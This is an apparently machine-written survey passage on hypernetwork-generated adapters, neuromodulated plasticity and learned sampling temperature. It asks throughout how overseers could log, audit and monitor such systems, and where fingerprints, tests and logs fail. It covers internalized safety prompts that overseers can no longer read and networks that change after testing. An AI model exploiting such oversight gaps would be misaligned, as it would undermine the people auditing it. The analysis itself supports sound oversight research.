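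The system also needs a way to choose the code. When the task was unknown, one of the team's methods tried every stored code and kept the one that gave the least uncertain prediction. This worked well on the shuffled digits. As von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge, the method relies on networks giving uncertain predictions for unfamiliar inputs, which they often don't. If the wrong code gave the most confident prediction, the whole network would get the wrong weights.

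### From a code to a low-rank adapter

Generating every weight of a language model would be impractical, so current systems generate adapters. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + αBA

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank. The factor α sets the adapter's strength. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, A and B each have 8 × 4,096 entries, or 65,536 in total, which is 1/256 as many.

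Suppose a smooth hypernetwork generates these 65,536 numbers from a 64-number code. The adapters it generates all lie on a surface of at most 64 dimensions within the 65,536-dimensional space of possible adapters. Similarly, a thread in a room is one-dimensional however it winds. The limit is still 64 if the same code generates adapters for every layer.

An auditor could therefore log 64 numbers and later rebuild the adapter from them, but would need the same generator, because one trained from a different starting point would produce an unrelated adapter from the same numbers. Whether such a record is enough to predict behavior is a separate question. A small code can also produce very different adapters, just as a one-dimensional thread can pass through every part of a room.

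Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, generate an adapter from a plain-language description of a task. According to the news article *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, they trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks. An existing language model turns the description into a list of numbers, and the hypernetwork combines this list with a code for each layer. The article gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks for the model Mistral-7B-Instruct:

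| Setting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.8% |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6% |
| One fixed adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% |
| Adapter generated from the description | 67.7% |

The generated adapters score 11.9 points higher than the plain prompt, but the fixed adapter, which ignores the description, already scores 10.5 points higher. Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, reran the comparison and got 65.4% for the fixed adapter and 66.4% for the generated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Charakorn and colleagues report in a conference poster that descriptions mismatched to the task give worse results, so the description does have some effect. Still, most of the benefit on these benchmarks seems to come from something all the adapters share.

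The poster also notes that most of the hypernetwork's parameters are in its output layer, which has to produce every entry of A and B. Zhyper avoids this by training A and B once for all tasks. Its hypernetwork outputs only r scaling factors for each adapted matrix:

ΔW = z₁P₁ + z₂P₂ + … + z_r P_r

Each P_k is a fixed rank-one pattern made from a column of one trained matrix and a row of the other. This applies Ha's shortcut to an adapter. Abdalla and colleagues trained 4.2 million parameters instead of 110 million and lost half a point of accuracy (65.9%). Their system adapts two matrices in each of Mistral's 32 layers at rank 8, so a description becomes 512 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million in the full adapter. Each number always multiplies the same pattern, so a researcher could vary one number, measure what changes, and use the result when examining the next description.

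### Doc-to-LoRA, step by step

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the task description with a whole document. The aim is for a model to answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The main tests used Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers.

1. The unmodified model processes the document, and the system collects the activations of every token at every layer.
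2. For each layer, the hypernetwork condenses these activations into eight lists of numbers. Eight learned queries determine how much each token contributes to each list, so the result has the same size for any length of document.
3. An output stage turns each list into one row of A and one column of B. Eight lists give a rank-8 adapter.
4. The system adds the adapter to one weight matrix in each layer and drops the document from the prompt.
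5. If the document is longer than about 8,000 tokens, the system splits it into chunks and stacks their adapters. Three chunks give rank 24.

During training, the same model with the document in its prompt serves as the teacher. The hypernetwork learns to minimize

KL( p(answer | question, document) ‖ p_adapted(answer | question) )

averaged over many documents and questions. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The hypernetwork has 309 million parameters, and as Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* explains, the company pays for its training once and then gets each new adapter almost for free.

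Doc-to-LoRA tested whether a model could recall a four-digit number hidden in a long filler text. The hypernetwork for this test was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but the adapted model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens. The unmodified model, with the text in its prompt, failed once the text exceeded its 8,000-token limit. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the model's score with the passage in its prompt. Generating an adapter took less than a second. Training one in the ordinary way took about 40 seconds using the test question itself, and more than 100 seconds when practice questions had to be generated first.

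The adapters can also carry kinds of information that never appeared in training. When a vision-language model processed the input, the text-only model sorted pictures into ten classes with 75% accuracy, although neither it nor the hypernetwork had trained on images. In another experiment, the question went into the adapter and the passage stayed in the prompt. The model often produced the right words, but as part of long answers. An auditor who has tested a generator on ordinary documents therefore knows little about what other information its adapters could carry.

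Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization", because they otherwise have to stay in context throughout deployment. Internalizing them would save computation but also remove text that an overseer can currently read. Losing 17.5% of the score may be acceptable on reading questions, but a similar loss would not be acceptable on a rule against deleting files.

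### The geometry of generated adapters

If a generator produces all the adapters, they should resemble one another more than adapters trained separately. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance for Doc-to-LoRA and for *SHINE* (2026), another hypernetwork that turns text into adapters. They treated each passage's adapter as one long list of numbers and calculated two statistics. The first is the share of the adapters' total energy (the sum of all squared entries) that lies along a single best-fitting direction. The second is the average cosine between pairs of adapters, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

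| Adapters | Base model | Energy in the top direction | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma-2-2B | 15.5% | 0.144 |
| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 0.888 |
| Trained separately for each passage | Both | 0.2% to 2.6% | 0.001 to 0.025 |

So two SHINE adapters for unrelated passages are nearly parallel. The measurements cover only the weights, so we can only guess how the shared direction affects behavior. It may hold a general habit that the training task rewards. Charakorn and colleagues suspect something similar in their own system, where the model might learn to assume that every question is about the stored document. A shared habit would also fit the Text-to-LoRA results, where one fixed adapter gave most of the benefit.

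Inspecting raw SHINE adapters would mostly reveal what they have in common. It would make more sense to estimate the common part from a large sample, test its effects once, and subtract it before comparing adapters. The remainder is still large. The average SHINE adapter has a size of 209 (the square root of its energy), so the 11% of energy outside the top direction corresponds to a size of about 70, at least eight times that of a complete adapter trained separately on the same model.

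SHINE adapters share a strong common direction, which makes outliers easy to detect. An adapter with a cosine of 0.2 to the others would be a clear warning, whereas separately trained adapters are all nearly at right angles to each other, so none stands out. But if SHINE generated an adapter from a harmful document, its cosine to the others would probably look normal.

Changing the generator's internal code seems to work better than changing the weights directly. When Yang and colleagues combined several documents into one adapter, merging the codes before generating the adapter consistently gave better answers than merging finished adapters. However, these codes are large. Doc-to-LoRA uses eight lists per layer, or 208 lists for a single chunk, which is too many for anyone to monitor by eye.

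*LatentSkill* (2026) offers a much simpler control, a single number α that sets the strength of a generated adapter. The method uses the same generator architecture as SHINE to turn written instructions for an AI agent into rank-8 adapters. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, the agent completed 74.3% of tasks in familiar settings with the adapters, compared with 52.9% with the same instructions in its prompt. α can be adjusted continuously, and setting it to zero restores the original model exactly. It is therefore a one-dimensional global state variable, but it controls only how strongly the instructions act, and its value gives no information about their content.

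Adding two adapters also doesn't simply add their strengths. Two adapters of length 1 at right angles have a sum of length 1.41, but at SHINE's average cosine of 0.888 the sum has length 1.94, so whatever they share nearly doubles. *LatentSkill* warns of this effect and suggests splitting instructions into parts, so that a part common to two skills is added only once. Adapters for different domains form separate clusters, which might let an inspector identify an adapter's general subject. The paper counts the removal of readable instructions from the prompt as an advantage, but an overseer loses the ability to read them unless someone keeps the text and records which generator version processed it.

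### Generating a steering vector

A hypernetwork can also generate a change to the activations instead of the weights. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork on about 16,000 instructions. It turns an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" into a steering vector and adds it to the residual stream at layer 20. A separate language model rated the output from 0 to 2, separately for whether it answered the user, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is an average of the three ratings that penalizes any low one.

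On 500 instructions that were new to the hypernetwork, the simplest version, which computes the vector from the instruction alone, scored 0.633 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. The best version, which also takes in the model's activations on the user's prompt, scored 0.934. Putting the instruction in the prompt still worked better, scoring 1.091. On instructions from the training set, the best version matched prompting.

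The simple version performs worse but is easier to inspect, because an auditor could store one vector per instruction and test it in advance. The better version produces a new vector for each prompt, even when the instruction is the same. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors for one instruction were similar, but vectors for different instructions also overlapped, partly because the prompts shared templates.

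### Dimensions, reach, speed and meaning

A short code is not necessarily a global state. *MoEGen* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses eight codes of 32 numbers each, but for every prompt, a router picks and mixes two of them separately for each adapted matrix. With four such matrices in each of 32 layers, an overseer would have to follow 128 separate choices per prompt. This flexibility improves accuracy, which averaged 87.9% on eight reasoning benchmarks with LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 80.8% for an ordinary fixed adapter.

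*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the state as text instead. When an agent fails at a task, a supervising model writes feedback. A hypernetwork converts the agent's standing instructions and the most recent feedback into a new adapter, which replaces the old one for the next attempt. The memory is therefore a short queue of notes that anyone can read, and nothing carries over in the weights themselves.

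| Design | What a log would hold | Reach | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | One code per task | All weights of the task network | At a change of task |
| Zhyper | 512 factors | Two matrices in every layer | With a new description |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 208 lists per chunk, or the document | One matrix in every layer | With a new document |
| HyperSteer, best version | One vector | Everything after layer 20 | With every prompt |
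| MoEGen | 128 choices of two codes | Four matrices in every layer | With every prompt |
| vSFT | Recent feedback notes | All adapted matrices | After a failed attempt |

Most of these designs change slowly enough for a person to follow, and most reach the whole network. Their main weakness is that their codes are hard to interpret, because nothing in training favors codes that a person could understand. Zhyper's factors keep a constant role, which makes them worth studying one by one. The notes in vSFT are far easier to understand, but the hypernetwork learns how to translate them into weights. Wen and colleagues built vSFT because agents often failed to follow such notes in their prompts, and it beat Reflexion, which keeps the notes in the prompt, by 13.9% in success rate on ALFWorld. Feedback can evidently have a stronger effect through the weights than through the prompt, so an overseer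 who reads a note still has to test the adapter to learn how strongly the note affects the agent.

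## How can a network control when it learns?

A hypernetwork sets the weights of another network. Some networks instead change their own connections while they run, and compute a signal that controls how much they change at each moment. This makes earlier tests of the network less reliable, because its connections keep changing after the test.

### Hebbian change with a switch

Many of these designs build on Hebbian change, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a connection grows stronger when the sending unit and the receiving unit are active one after the other. The rule needs only those two activities and no loss function, but it stores a meaningless coincidence as readily as a useful association.

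Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, gave the network a switch for this process. Each connection from unit i to unit j has a fixed part and a plastic part:

strength(t) = w + α × Hebb(t)

Hebb(t+1) = clip(Hebb(t) + M(t) × x_i(t−1) × x_j(t))

Here x_i and x_j are the two activities, and clip keeps the result between −1 and 1. Ordinary training sets the fixed weight w and the factor α, which determines how strongly the plastic part contributes. Hebb starts each episode at zero and changes only during the episode. The network computes the modulatory signal M(t) as an additional output.

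Suppose both activities are 1, Hebb is 0, w is 0.2 and α is 0.4. If M is 0, the connection strength stays at 0.2. If M is 0.5, Hebb rises to 0.5 and the connection strength doubles to 0.4. If M is then −0.5 and both activities are again 1, Hebb returns to 0 and the connection strength to 0.2.

The undoing isn't always exact. Starting from 0, Hebb ends at 0.5 after M values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, because the clip discards the third increase. If the −0.5 comes first, Hebb ends at 1. The total of M therefore doesn't determine the connection's strength, even when both activities are constant.

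A reward usually arrives some time after the activity that earned it, when the units responsible may have gone quiet. Backpropamine's second version therefore adds an eligibility trace E, a fading record of recent joint activity at each connection:

E(t+1) = (1 − η) × E(t) + η × x_i(t−1) × x_j(t)

Hebb(t+1) = clip(Hebb(t) + M(t) × E(t))

If η is 0.5 and the two units are active together once, E is 0.5 right afterwards, then falls to 0.25 and then 0.125. If M reaches 1 at that third moment, Hebb rises by 0.125 even though both units are silent by then. The idea comes from experiments in which dopamine made changes permanent at synapses that had been active up to about a second earlier.

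### What the early tests found

Networks with a learning switch existed before Backpropamine. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) reviews two decades of work in which simulated evolution designed networks that keep learning. Those with modulated plasticity were small, typically with hundreds of connections, because evolution finds improvements by trial and error. In Backpropamine, gradient descent can train the modulating signal along with the weights, which made much larger networks possible.

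The first test imitated an animal experiment. Each episode had four new cues, all random 20-bit strings, and one was the target. The network received two cues in a row and had to answer whether the target was among them, for a reward of 1 or −1. It had about 15 attempts per episode, so it had to memorize the cues and identify the target at the same time. Both modulated versions learned the task, while networks with unmodulated Hebbian change and ordinary recurrent networks failed.

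When every episode used the same four simple cues, networks with unmodulated plasticity could also learn the task, though somewhat more slowly. The switch may therefore help most when a network has to store unfamiliar details together with their value. In a second test, networks had to find a hidden reward in a maze and then return to it from random squares. Modulated networks again collected more reward than those with unmodulated plasticity.

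The third test was language modeling on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that remain possible at each step, so lower is better. These are the results for LSTMs with 4.8 million parameters:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 104.26 |
| With unmodulated plasticity | 103.80 |
| With modulated plasticity | 102.65 |
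| With modulated plasticity and eligibility traces | 102.48 |

In a model with 24.2 million parameters, modulation lowered perplexity from 62.48 to 61.44. Both improvements are slightly under 2%. They come from small LSTMs, so they are little evidence of whether a modern transformer would benefit.

In the cue and maze tests, M was a single number for the whole recurrent layer. The smaller language model had one signal per LSTM layer, which worked better in preliminary experiments than one signal for the entire network or one per unit.

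M is harder to interpret. Miconi and colleagues plotted it for several networks that had successfully learned the cue task. It clearly reacted to reward, but in one network it tended to go negative after a positive reward, and in another it tended to do the opposite. In others it swung strongly up and then down. An auditor who had learned to interpret M in one network would therefore have to work out its meaning again in the next.

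*Exploring Neuromodulation for Dynamic Learning* (Daram, Yanguas-Gil and Kudithipudi, 2020) varies the rule in ModNet, a network modeled on part of the insect brain. ModNet's modulatory layer receives the output error and sets how fast the connections change, while the activities of the connected units determine the direction. The modulatory factor always lies between 0 and 1, so it can slow learning but can't reverse it as a negative M can. ModNet also needs the right answer to compute its error, and right answers are often unavailable once a system is in use.

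*Spikepropamine* (Schmidgall, Ashkanazy and colleagues, 2021) extended Backpropamine to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief all-or-nothing pulses. Brain-inspired chips run such networks but generally can't run the usual training algorithm. A plasticity rule trained beforehand lets these chips keep learning, so their connections change in the field, away from the people who tested them.

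### Gates that protect old knowledge

To keep a network from overwriting earlier tasks, von Oswald and colleagues penalized changes to the weights generated from old codes. Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, used gates instead. Their method, ANML (A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm), has two networks that both receive the input. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020), which adapted ANML to text, writes it in one line:

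f(x) = g(e(x) × h(x))

The prediction network consists of e, its early layers, and g, its final layer. The modulating network h outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each unit that feeds into g, and multiplies that unit's activity by it. This is gain control, and it affects learning as well, because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activity passing through it:

change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error at the output) × e_i(x) × h_i(x)

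A unit with an activity of 2 and a gate of 0.01 passes on only 0.02. For the same error, its outgoing weight changes a hundred times less than with the gate fully open. The gates therefore control which weights an image can change. They also reduce interference in the output; a switch that only turned learning on and off would not do this. Beaulieu and colleagues give the example of chess and cycling. Even if the two skills use separate connections, neither goes well when both send commands to the muscles at once.

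Training had an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the prediction network took 20 learning steps on images of one handwritten character. The outer loop measured the network's errors on that character and on 64 images drawn from all the training characters, then adjusted the gates and the starting weights so that the next round of learning would cause less forgetting. This process, repeated 20,000 times, directly rewarded learning without forgetting.

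For the test, the team froze the modulating network and the early layers. The final layer then learned 600 new characters in sequence from 15 images of each, with each image shown only once. After these 9,000 updates, ANML classified 63.8% of unseen images correctly. The best earlier method reached 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its last layer was trained. When ANML learned from the same images in random order, where forgetting is not a problem, it reached 71%, so learning in sequence reduced its accuracy by about a tenth.

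The gates cut the share of active units from 52.77% to 5.9%. Having fewer active units can't fully explain why the network forgets less, because the earlier method had even fewer (3.89%) and forgot far more. Which units are active matters too. When Beaulieu and colleagues classified new images by comparing only their gate values with those of labeled examples, they got 70.9% right, versus 24.3% with an untrained modulating network. Similar images evidently open similar gates, which keeps what the network learns about different characters partly separate.

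ANML's signal is not a global state variable, because it has one entry per unit, acts on a single layer and depends only on the current image, so nothing in it persists. But freezing the modulating network is useful because the same image then always opens the same gates. An auditor could map the gates once, before deployment, and know which weights each kind of input can change.

### NeuMoSync: four coefficients for every neuron

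After a long series of tasks, a network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. This is called loss of plasticity, and one cause is that more and more units stop responding to any input. Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, tackle it with a controller that adjusts every neuron in the network for every input. Each neuron has its current weights θ and a slow copy φ of those weights, and the controller supplies four coefficients, here called a, b, c and d:

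φ becomes 0.999 × φ + 0.001 × θ

v = a × θ + b × φ

u = v · z

output = u + d if u is positive, and c × u + d if u is negative

The neuron's inputs are z, and v holds the weights it uses. The first two coefficients mix the current weights with the slow copy. The third sets how much of a negative signal gets through, and the fourth is a shift. The coefficient a also affects learning, because the current weights θ affect the output only through the product a × θ. When a is close to zero, they have little influence on the output, and training changes them very little.

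The slow copy averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates. In the main test, shortening this span to about 100 updates lowered accuracy from 64.74% to 40.04%, and lengthening it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 30.43%. A copy that follows the current weights too closely preserves nothing, and the controller learns not to use one that lags too far behind.

The controller is a small transformer. It receives the current image and each neuron's position, statistics of its past activity and four learned numbers. Ordinary gradient descent trains the controller and the main network together, and training doesn't require a signal that a new task has begun.

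#### Results

The main test used random-label CIFAR-10. Each of the 100 tasks assigns random labels to 1,200 small photographs, so the network can only memorize the labels. The comparison methods included continual backpropagation, which resets neurons that have stopped being useful. The table gives accuracy at the end of each task, averaged over all tasks.

| Benchmark | NeuMoSync | Continual backpropagation | ANML |
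|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 64.74% | 38.21% | 14.27% |
| MNIST digits, random labels | 58.67% | 36.41% | 12.34% |
| CIFAR-10, class names swapped | 92.84% | 90.14% | 30.41% |
| MNIST digits, pixels shuffled | 74.36% | 69.21% | 47.23% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes in each task | 78.68% | 72.36% | 80.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, new classes in each task | 86.37% | 83.21% | 88.18% |

The large gains are on memorization. ANML scored higher on the two class-split benchmarks, where each task introduces new classes with their true labels. It had been trained on sample tasks beforehand, and the features it learned there are useful for new classes of real objects but of little use for arbitrary labels. Razavi Rohani and colleagues also suggest that ANML's training favors keeping old knowledge over learning new things quickly.

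NeuMoSync learned the random-label CIFAR-10 tasks more slowly than continual backpropagation when it started from random weights, and became the faster of the two only after training on earlier tasks. The labels of one task don't help with the next, so NeuMoSync must carry over something more general, such as a way of memorizing.

On this benchmark, accuracy fell to 47.51% with a controller that treats each neuron separately instead of applying one function with shared parameters to all of them. Another design, with shared parameters, reached 63.34%, close to the transformer's 64.74%. Sharing therefore seems to matter more than the type of controller. Resetting the controller after every task lowered accuracy to 59.38%, even with four times as much training per task. The gap was wider on the last tenth of the tasks, where accuracy was 57.94% with resets and 69.31% without them. Razavi Rohani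 and colleagues conclude that the controller mainly contributes a general skill at adjusting neurons, which it builds up from one task to the next.

When the controller set just one of the four coefficients, accuracy was only 11.85% to 23.38%, compared with 10% for guessing. An auditor who studied the coefficients one at a time would miss most of what they do together.

#### Global in reach, but not low-dimensional

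NeuMoSync's signal reaches the whole network, but its size grows with the number of neurons. The small network in the main test has 210 neurons, including its outputs, and the controller produces 840 coefficients for every image. For ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 4,500 neurons by the paper's count, the controller would produce about 18,000. A reduced version of the controller takes input from only a tenth of those neurons, but it still outputs coefficients for all of them and more than doubles the running time (from 86 to 202 milliseconds).

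One experiment came closer to a global state variable by replacing the separate values of a and b with one value of each for the entire network, while leaving c and d specific to each neuron. Accuracy fell, noticeably on the later tasks with swapped class names, but did not collapse. Removing the image from the controller's input, which would make the signal depend only on the network's own condition, also hurt performance. With random labels, the network then gradually lost its ability to learn. The versions that would be easier to monitor therefore performed worse.

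Averages over neurons may still be useful to an overseer. At each change of task on random-label CIFAR-10, the average size of *a* dropped sharply as the errors jumped, and the controller's activity rose, even though nobody had told the system about the change. A person watching the average size of *a* would have had a fairly good indication that the network was facing something new.

### When the tested model is not the model in use

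Soltoggio and colleagues point out that conventional networks have static weights once deployed. Auditors rely on this. They test a file of weights, record its digital fingerprint, and can later confirm that the same file is running. New inputs can still produce unexpected behavior, but the network processes the same input in the same context with the same weights.

A Backpropamine network could change while its file's fingerprint stays the same. The file holds w and α, which don't change, while Hebb exists only in the running system. Two copies of the same approved file can therefore respond differently to the same question after a few hundred steps of different experience. An auditor who tests a freshly started copy has tested the network only with every Hebb at zero.

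The design limits how far the network can drift. Hebb stays between −1 and 1, so each connection stays between w − |α| and w + |α|. Anyone with the file can calculate this range before deployment. But a layer of 200 units has 40,000 plastic connections, each with its own range, and no test could cover all the combinations. Resetting Hebb to zero at the start of each episode helps more, because it returns the network to the state in which it was tested at known times.

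M adds a record of when the network changed. Activities in these networks lie between −1 and 1, so in one step M can move Hebb by at most its own size. Over a whole session, no connection can have moved by more than

|α| × (|M(1)| + |M(2)| + … + |M(T)|)

If the sizes of M add up to 0.05 and the largest α is 2, no connection has changed by more than 0.1. The bound also holds with eligibility traces. For the language models, the calculation would also have to include a fixed factor that scales M for each connection or neuron. An overseer could log the size of M at each step, keep a running total and repeat the safety tests whenever the total passed a threshold. That seems a better use of testing time than a fixed schedule, because a network can change a lot in one hour and then hardly at all for a week.

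The log shows when learning happened and gives an upper limit on how much. It doesn't show what the network learned, because the same M strengthens different connections depending on which units are active. To find that out, an auditor would also need the inputs, and could replay them from the last reset to rebuild the plastic part. With eligibility traces, the relevant inputs arrive shortly before M rises, so a log that starts recording only when M is large would miss them.

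A flat log of M doesn't prove that behavior stayed the same, either. Backpropamine's networks are recurrent and can store information in their activations while M is zero, as could the frozen network that Jane Wang and colleagues tested. Anyone who treats M as the complete record of learning will miss that information.

NeuMoSync poses a different problem because ordinary training continues throughout and changes the stored weights at every update. A fingerprint would always show a difference, so an auditor might instead measure how far the weights have turned from their tested direction. That measure would have been misleading on random-label CIFAR-10, where the stored weights hardly changed direction from one task to the next, while the weights the second layer used turned considerably.

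Suppose a neuron has current weights θ = (1, 0.1) and a slow copy φ = (1, 0), which point in almost the same direction. With a = 1 and b = −0.9, the weights in use, aθ + bφ, are (0.1, 0.1). Changing b to −1 makes them (0, 0.1), a turn of 45 degrees, even though θ and φ stay the same. Razavi Rohani and colleagues found that a and b tended to have opposite signs and similar sizes, and they propose that this near-cancellation explains why the network adapts quickly. If they are right, an auditor has to record both the coefficients and the weights, since neither alone is enough to reconstruct the network that produced a given output.

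Test results also go out of date as a network learns. NeuMoSync is designed to keep a network able to learn, but it needs help to retain earlier tasks. In one experiment, the team added a store of 4,000 past examples for rehearsal and trained the network on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100. The network averaged 95.68% accuracy on the last quarter of the tasks while learning them, but by the end of the sequence its average accuracy on earlier tasks was 18.91%. An auditor who approved the network on an early task would have been right at the time, but could not have told from its performance on the current task that the approval was out of date.

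## How can a model set its own randomness?

A language model's sampler draws each token at random, based on the scores (logits) of the possible next tokens. Temperature controls how random the draw is. It is a much simpler signal than NeuMoSync's coefficients, because it is a single number and doesn't change the network's weights. Users have usually set the temperature, but a small added network can also set it while the model generates text.

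### What temperature does to the scores

The sampler turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes as the most basic source of exploration in training language models:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at T = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the top token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 67%.

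| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.47 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one token is certain and 1.58 bits when three tokens are equally likely.

Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z(1) − z(2)) / T), where z(1) and z(2) are their logits, and it stays above 1 as long as the first logit is higher. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

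Many samplers also apply a cutoff called top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. With p at 0.9, the sampler drops the third token at T = 1, because the other two already add up to 91%, but keeps it at T = 2, where they add up to 81%. Working out the probabilities therefore requires knowing both T and p.

Each chosen token also becomes the model's next input, as *N-GRPO* (2026) describes, so small differences accumulate. Over ten choices like the one in the table, the chance of picking the top token every time is 24% at T = 0.5, 1.7% at T = 1 and 0.1% at T = 2.

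### Four uses of the same number

The user usually sets the temperature in the request, and it applies to the whole response. Vendors often recommend a value, such as 0.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

Engineers also fit a temperature after training to calibrate a model, so that answers it gives with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a model choosing between two options assigns 95% probability to its answers but is right only 80% of the time. A probability of 95% corresponds to a logit gap of 2.94 and 80% to a gap of 1.39, so dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.12 lowers the probability to 80% without changing which answer ranks first. This temperature corrects the model's confidence estimate and need not make its output more random.

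Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few choices until it hardly explores others, a problem called entropy collapse. To counter this, Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm, adds α × entropy to the reward. Its self-tuning version raises α when entropy is below a target and lowers it when entropy is above. Researchers call α a temperature because the best policy under this reward picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Doya's rule has the same form, with noradrenaline setting 1/α.

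Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, object that nobody knows the best entropy level during training. Their method instead learns which sampling temperatures to use. For each response, it calculates how probable that response would have been at several candidate temperatures. It then gives more weight to temperatures that make above-average responses likely and less weight to those that make poor responses likely. The method uses these weights only during training, so they don't set the finished model's temperature.

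The remaining possibility is for the model to predict a temperature at each token while it is in use.

### Adaptive Decoding

In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) were the first to train such a predictor directly on preferences between responses. They added a small three-layer network to a frozen Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The network takes the hidden state (the list of numbers that the last layer produces for the current token) and assigns a probability to each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. One version chooses a temperature once per response, and another chooses one at every token.

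No one can label the right temperature for a token, so the team had the model write several responses to each prompt, with temperatures drawn from the predictor. A reward model or a check of the answer then picked the best response and the worst. Training minimized

loss = −log σ(β log P(τ_best) − β log P(τ_worst))

where τ_best and τ_worst are the temperatures used in the two responses, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. This makes the temperatures behind the better response more likely.

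After training on a mixture of tasks, the per-response version set low temperatures for school math and high ones for stories. It used 0 for a question about the capital of Guinea-Bissau and 1 for a story about a bitter rivalry. In another test, every sentence of a story had to begin with "Ab". The per-token version set an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of each sentence, where the rule applied, and 0.55 elsewhere.

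The gains in quality were modest. On general instructions, the per-response version won between 51% and 55% of comparisons with fixed temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 81.59%, the same as greedy decoding. The per-token version scored slightly lower with a single response, at about 80.5%. When the answer was chosen by a vote among eight responses, it reached 87.95%, compared with 87.46% for the best fixed temperature.

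### AutoDeco

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, introduced AutoDeco, which predicts both settings at every token:

T = temperature head(h)

P = top-p head(h, T)

Here h is the hidden state and P is the cutoff. The second head also receives T because the effect of a cutoff depends on the temperature.

Training adjusts the heads to make the correct next token more probable, which requires a gradient. An ordinary cutoff gives none, since a token is either in or out. During training, AutoDeco therefore multiplies the probability of each token beyond the cutoff by exp(−30 × (c − P)), where c is the cumulative probability at that token and P is the cutoff. This factor falls smoothly from 1 at the cutoff to almost 0 far beyond it. Training also skipped many positions where the model's top choice was already correct, because these would teach the temperature head to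 predict values near zero.

Training the heads took only 400 steps, with the language model frozen. On four sets of competition math problems, they raised the average accuracy of each of four models by 0.5 to 3.5 points over sampling at T = 1 with no cutoff. The largest gain, from 42.59% to 46.05%, was for a version of Llama. Wang and colleagues also used the test questions to search for the best fixed settings, and AutoDeco's accuracy came within a point of what those settings achieved. So a good fixed setting for each task would bring most of the same benefit. But that setting is hard to know in advance because it varies by task. The best temperature for the Llama model was 0.8 on one math contest and 0.3 on a set of science questions.

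Adding a wish for more varied answers to the prompt occasionally raised the temperature the heads predicted, although nobody had trained them to do this. After some extra training, the effect became reliable. A request for low diversity lowered the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and a request for high diversity raised it to 0.82. But a request for no randomness at all lowered the temperature only modestly, not to near zero, so an overseer who wants greedy decoding would still have to override the head.

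### Learning from correct answers

Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, used reinforcement learning to train an adapter that sets the temperature of a frozen Qwen3-4B model at each token. The adapter picks 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.25 based on the hidden state and, in one version, the number of tokens left before the length limit. It was rewarded only when the final answer was correct.

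On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the results depended slightly on the style of prompt:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 71–72% |
| Adapter that receives only the entropy | 72% |
| Adapter without the remaining length | 78% |
| Full adapter | 81–82% |

The entropy-only adapter tests whether the full adapter simply samples more randomly wherever the model is uncertain. The entropy-only version brought almost no improvement, so the full adapter must use other information in the hidden state. The full adapter did tend to keep more randomness at uncertain tokens, but Su and colleagues found no simple rule that explained its choices. Overseers can easily read the chosen temperature at every token, but to learn why it was chosen they would have to interpret the model's activations, which they already struggle to do.

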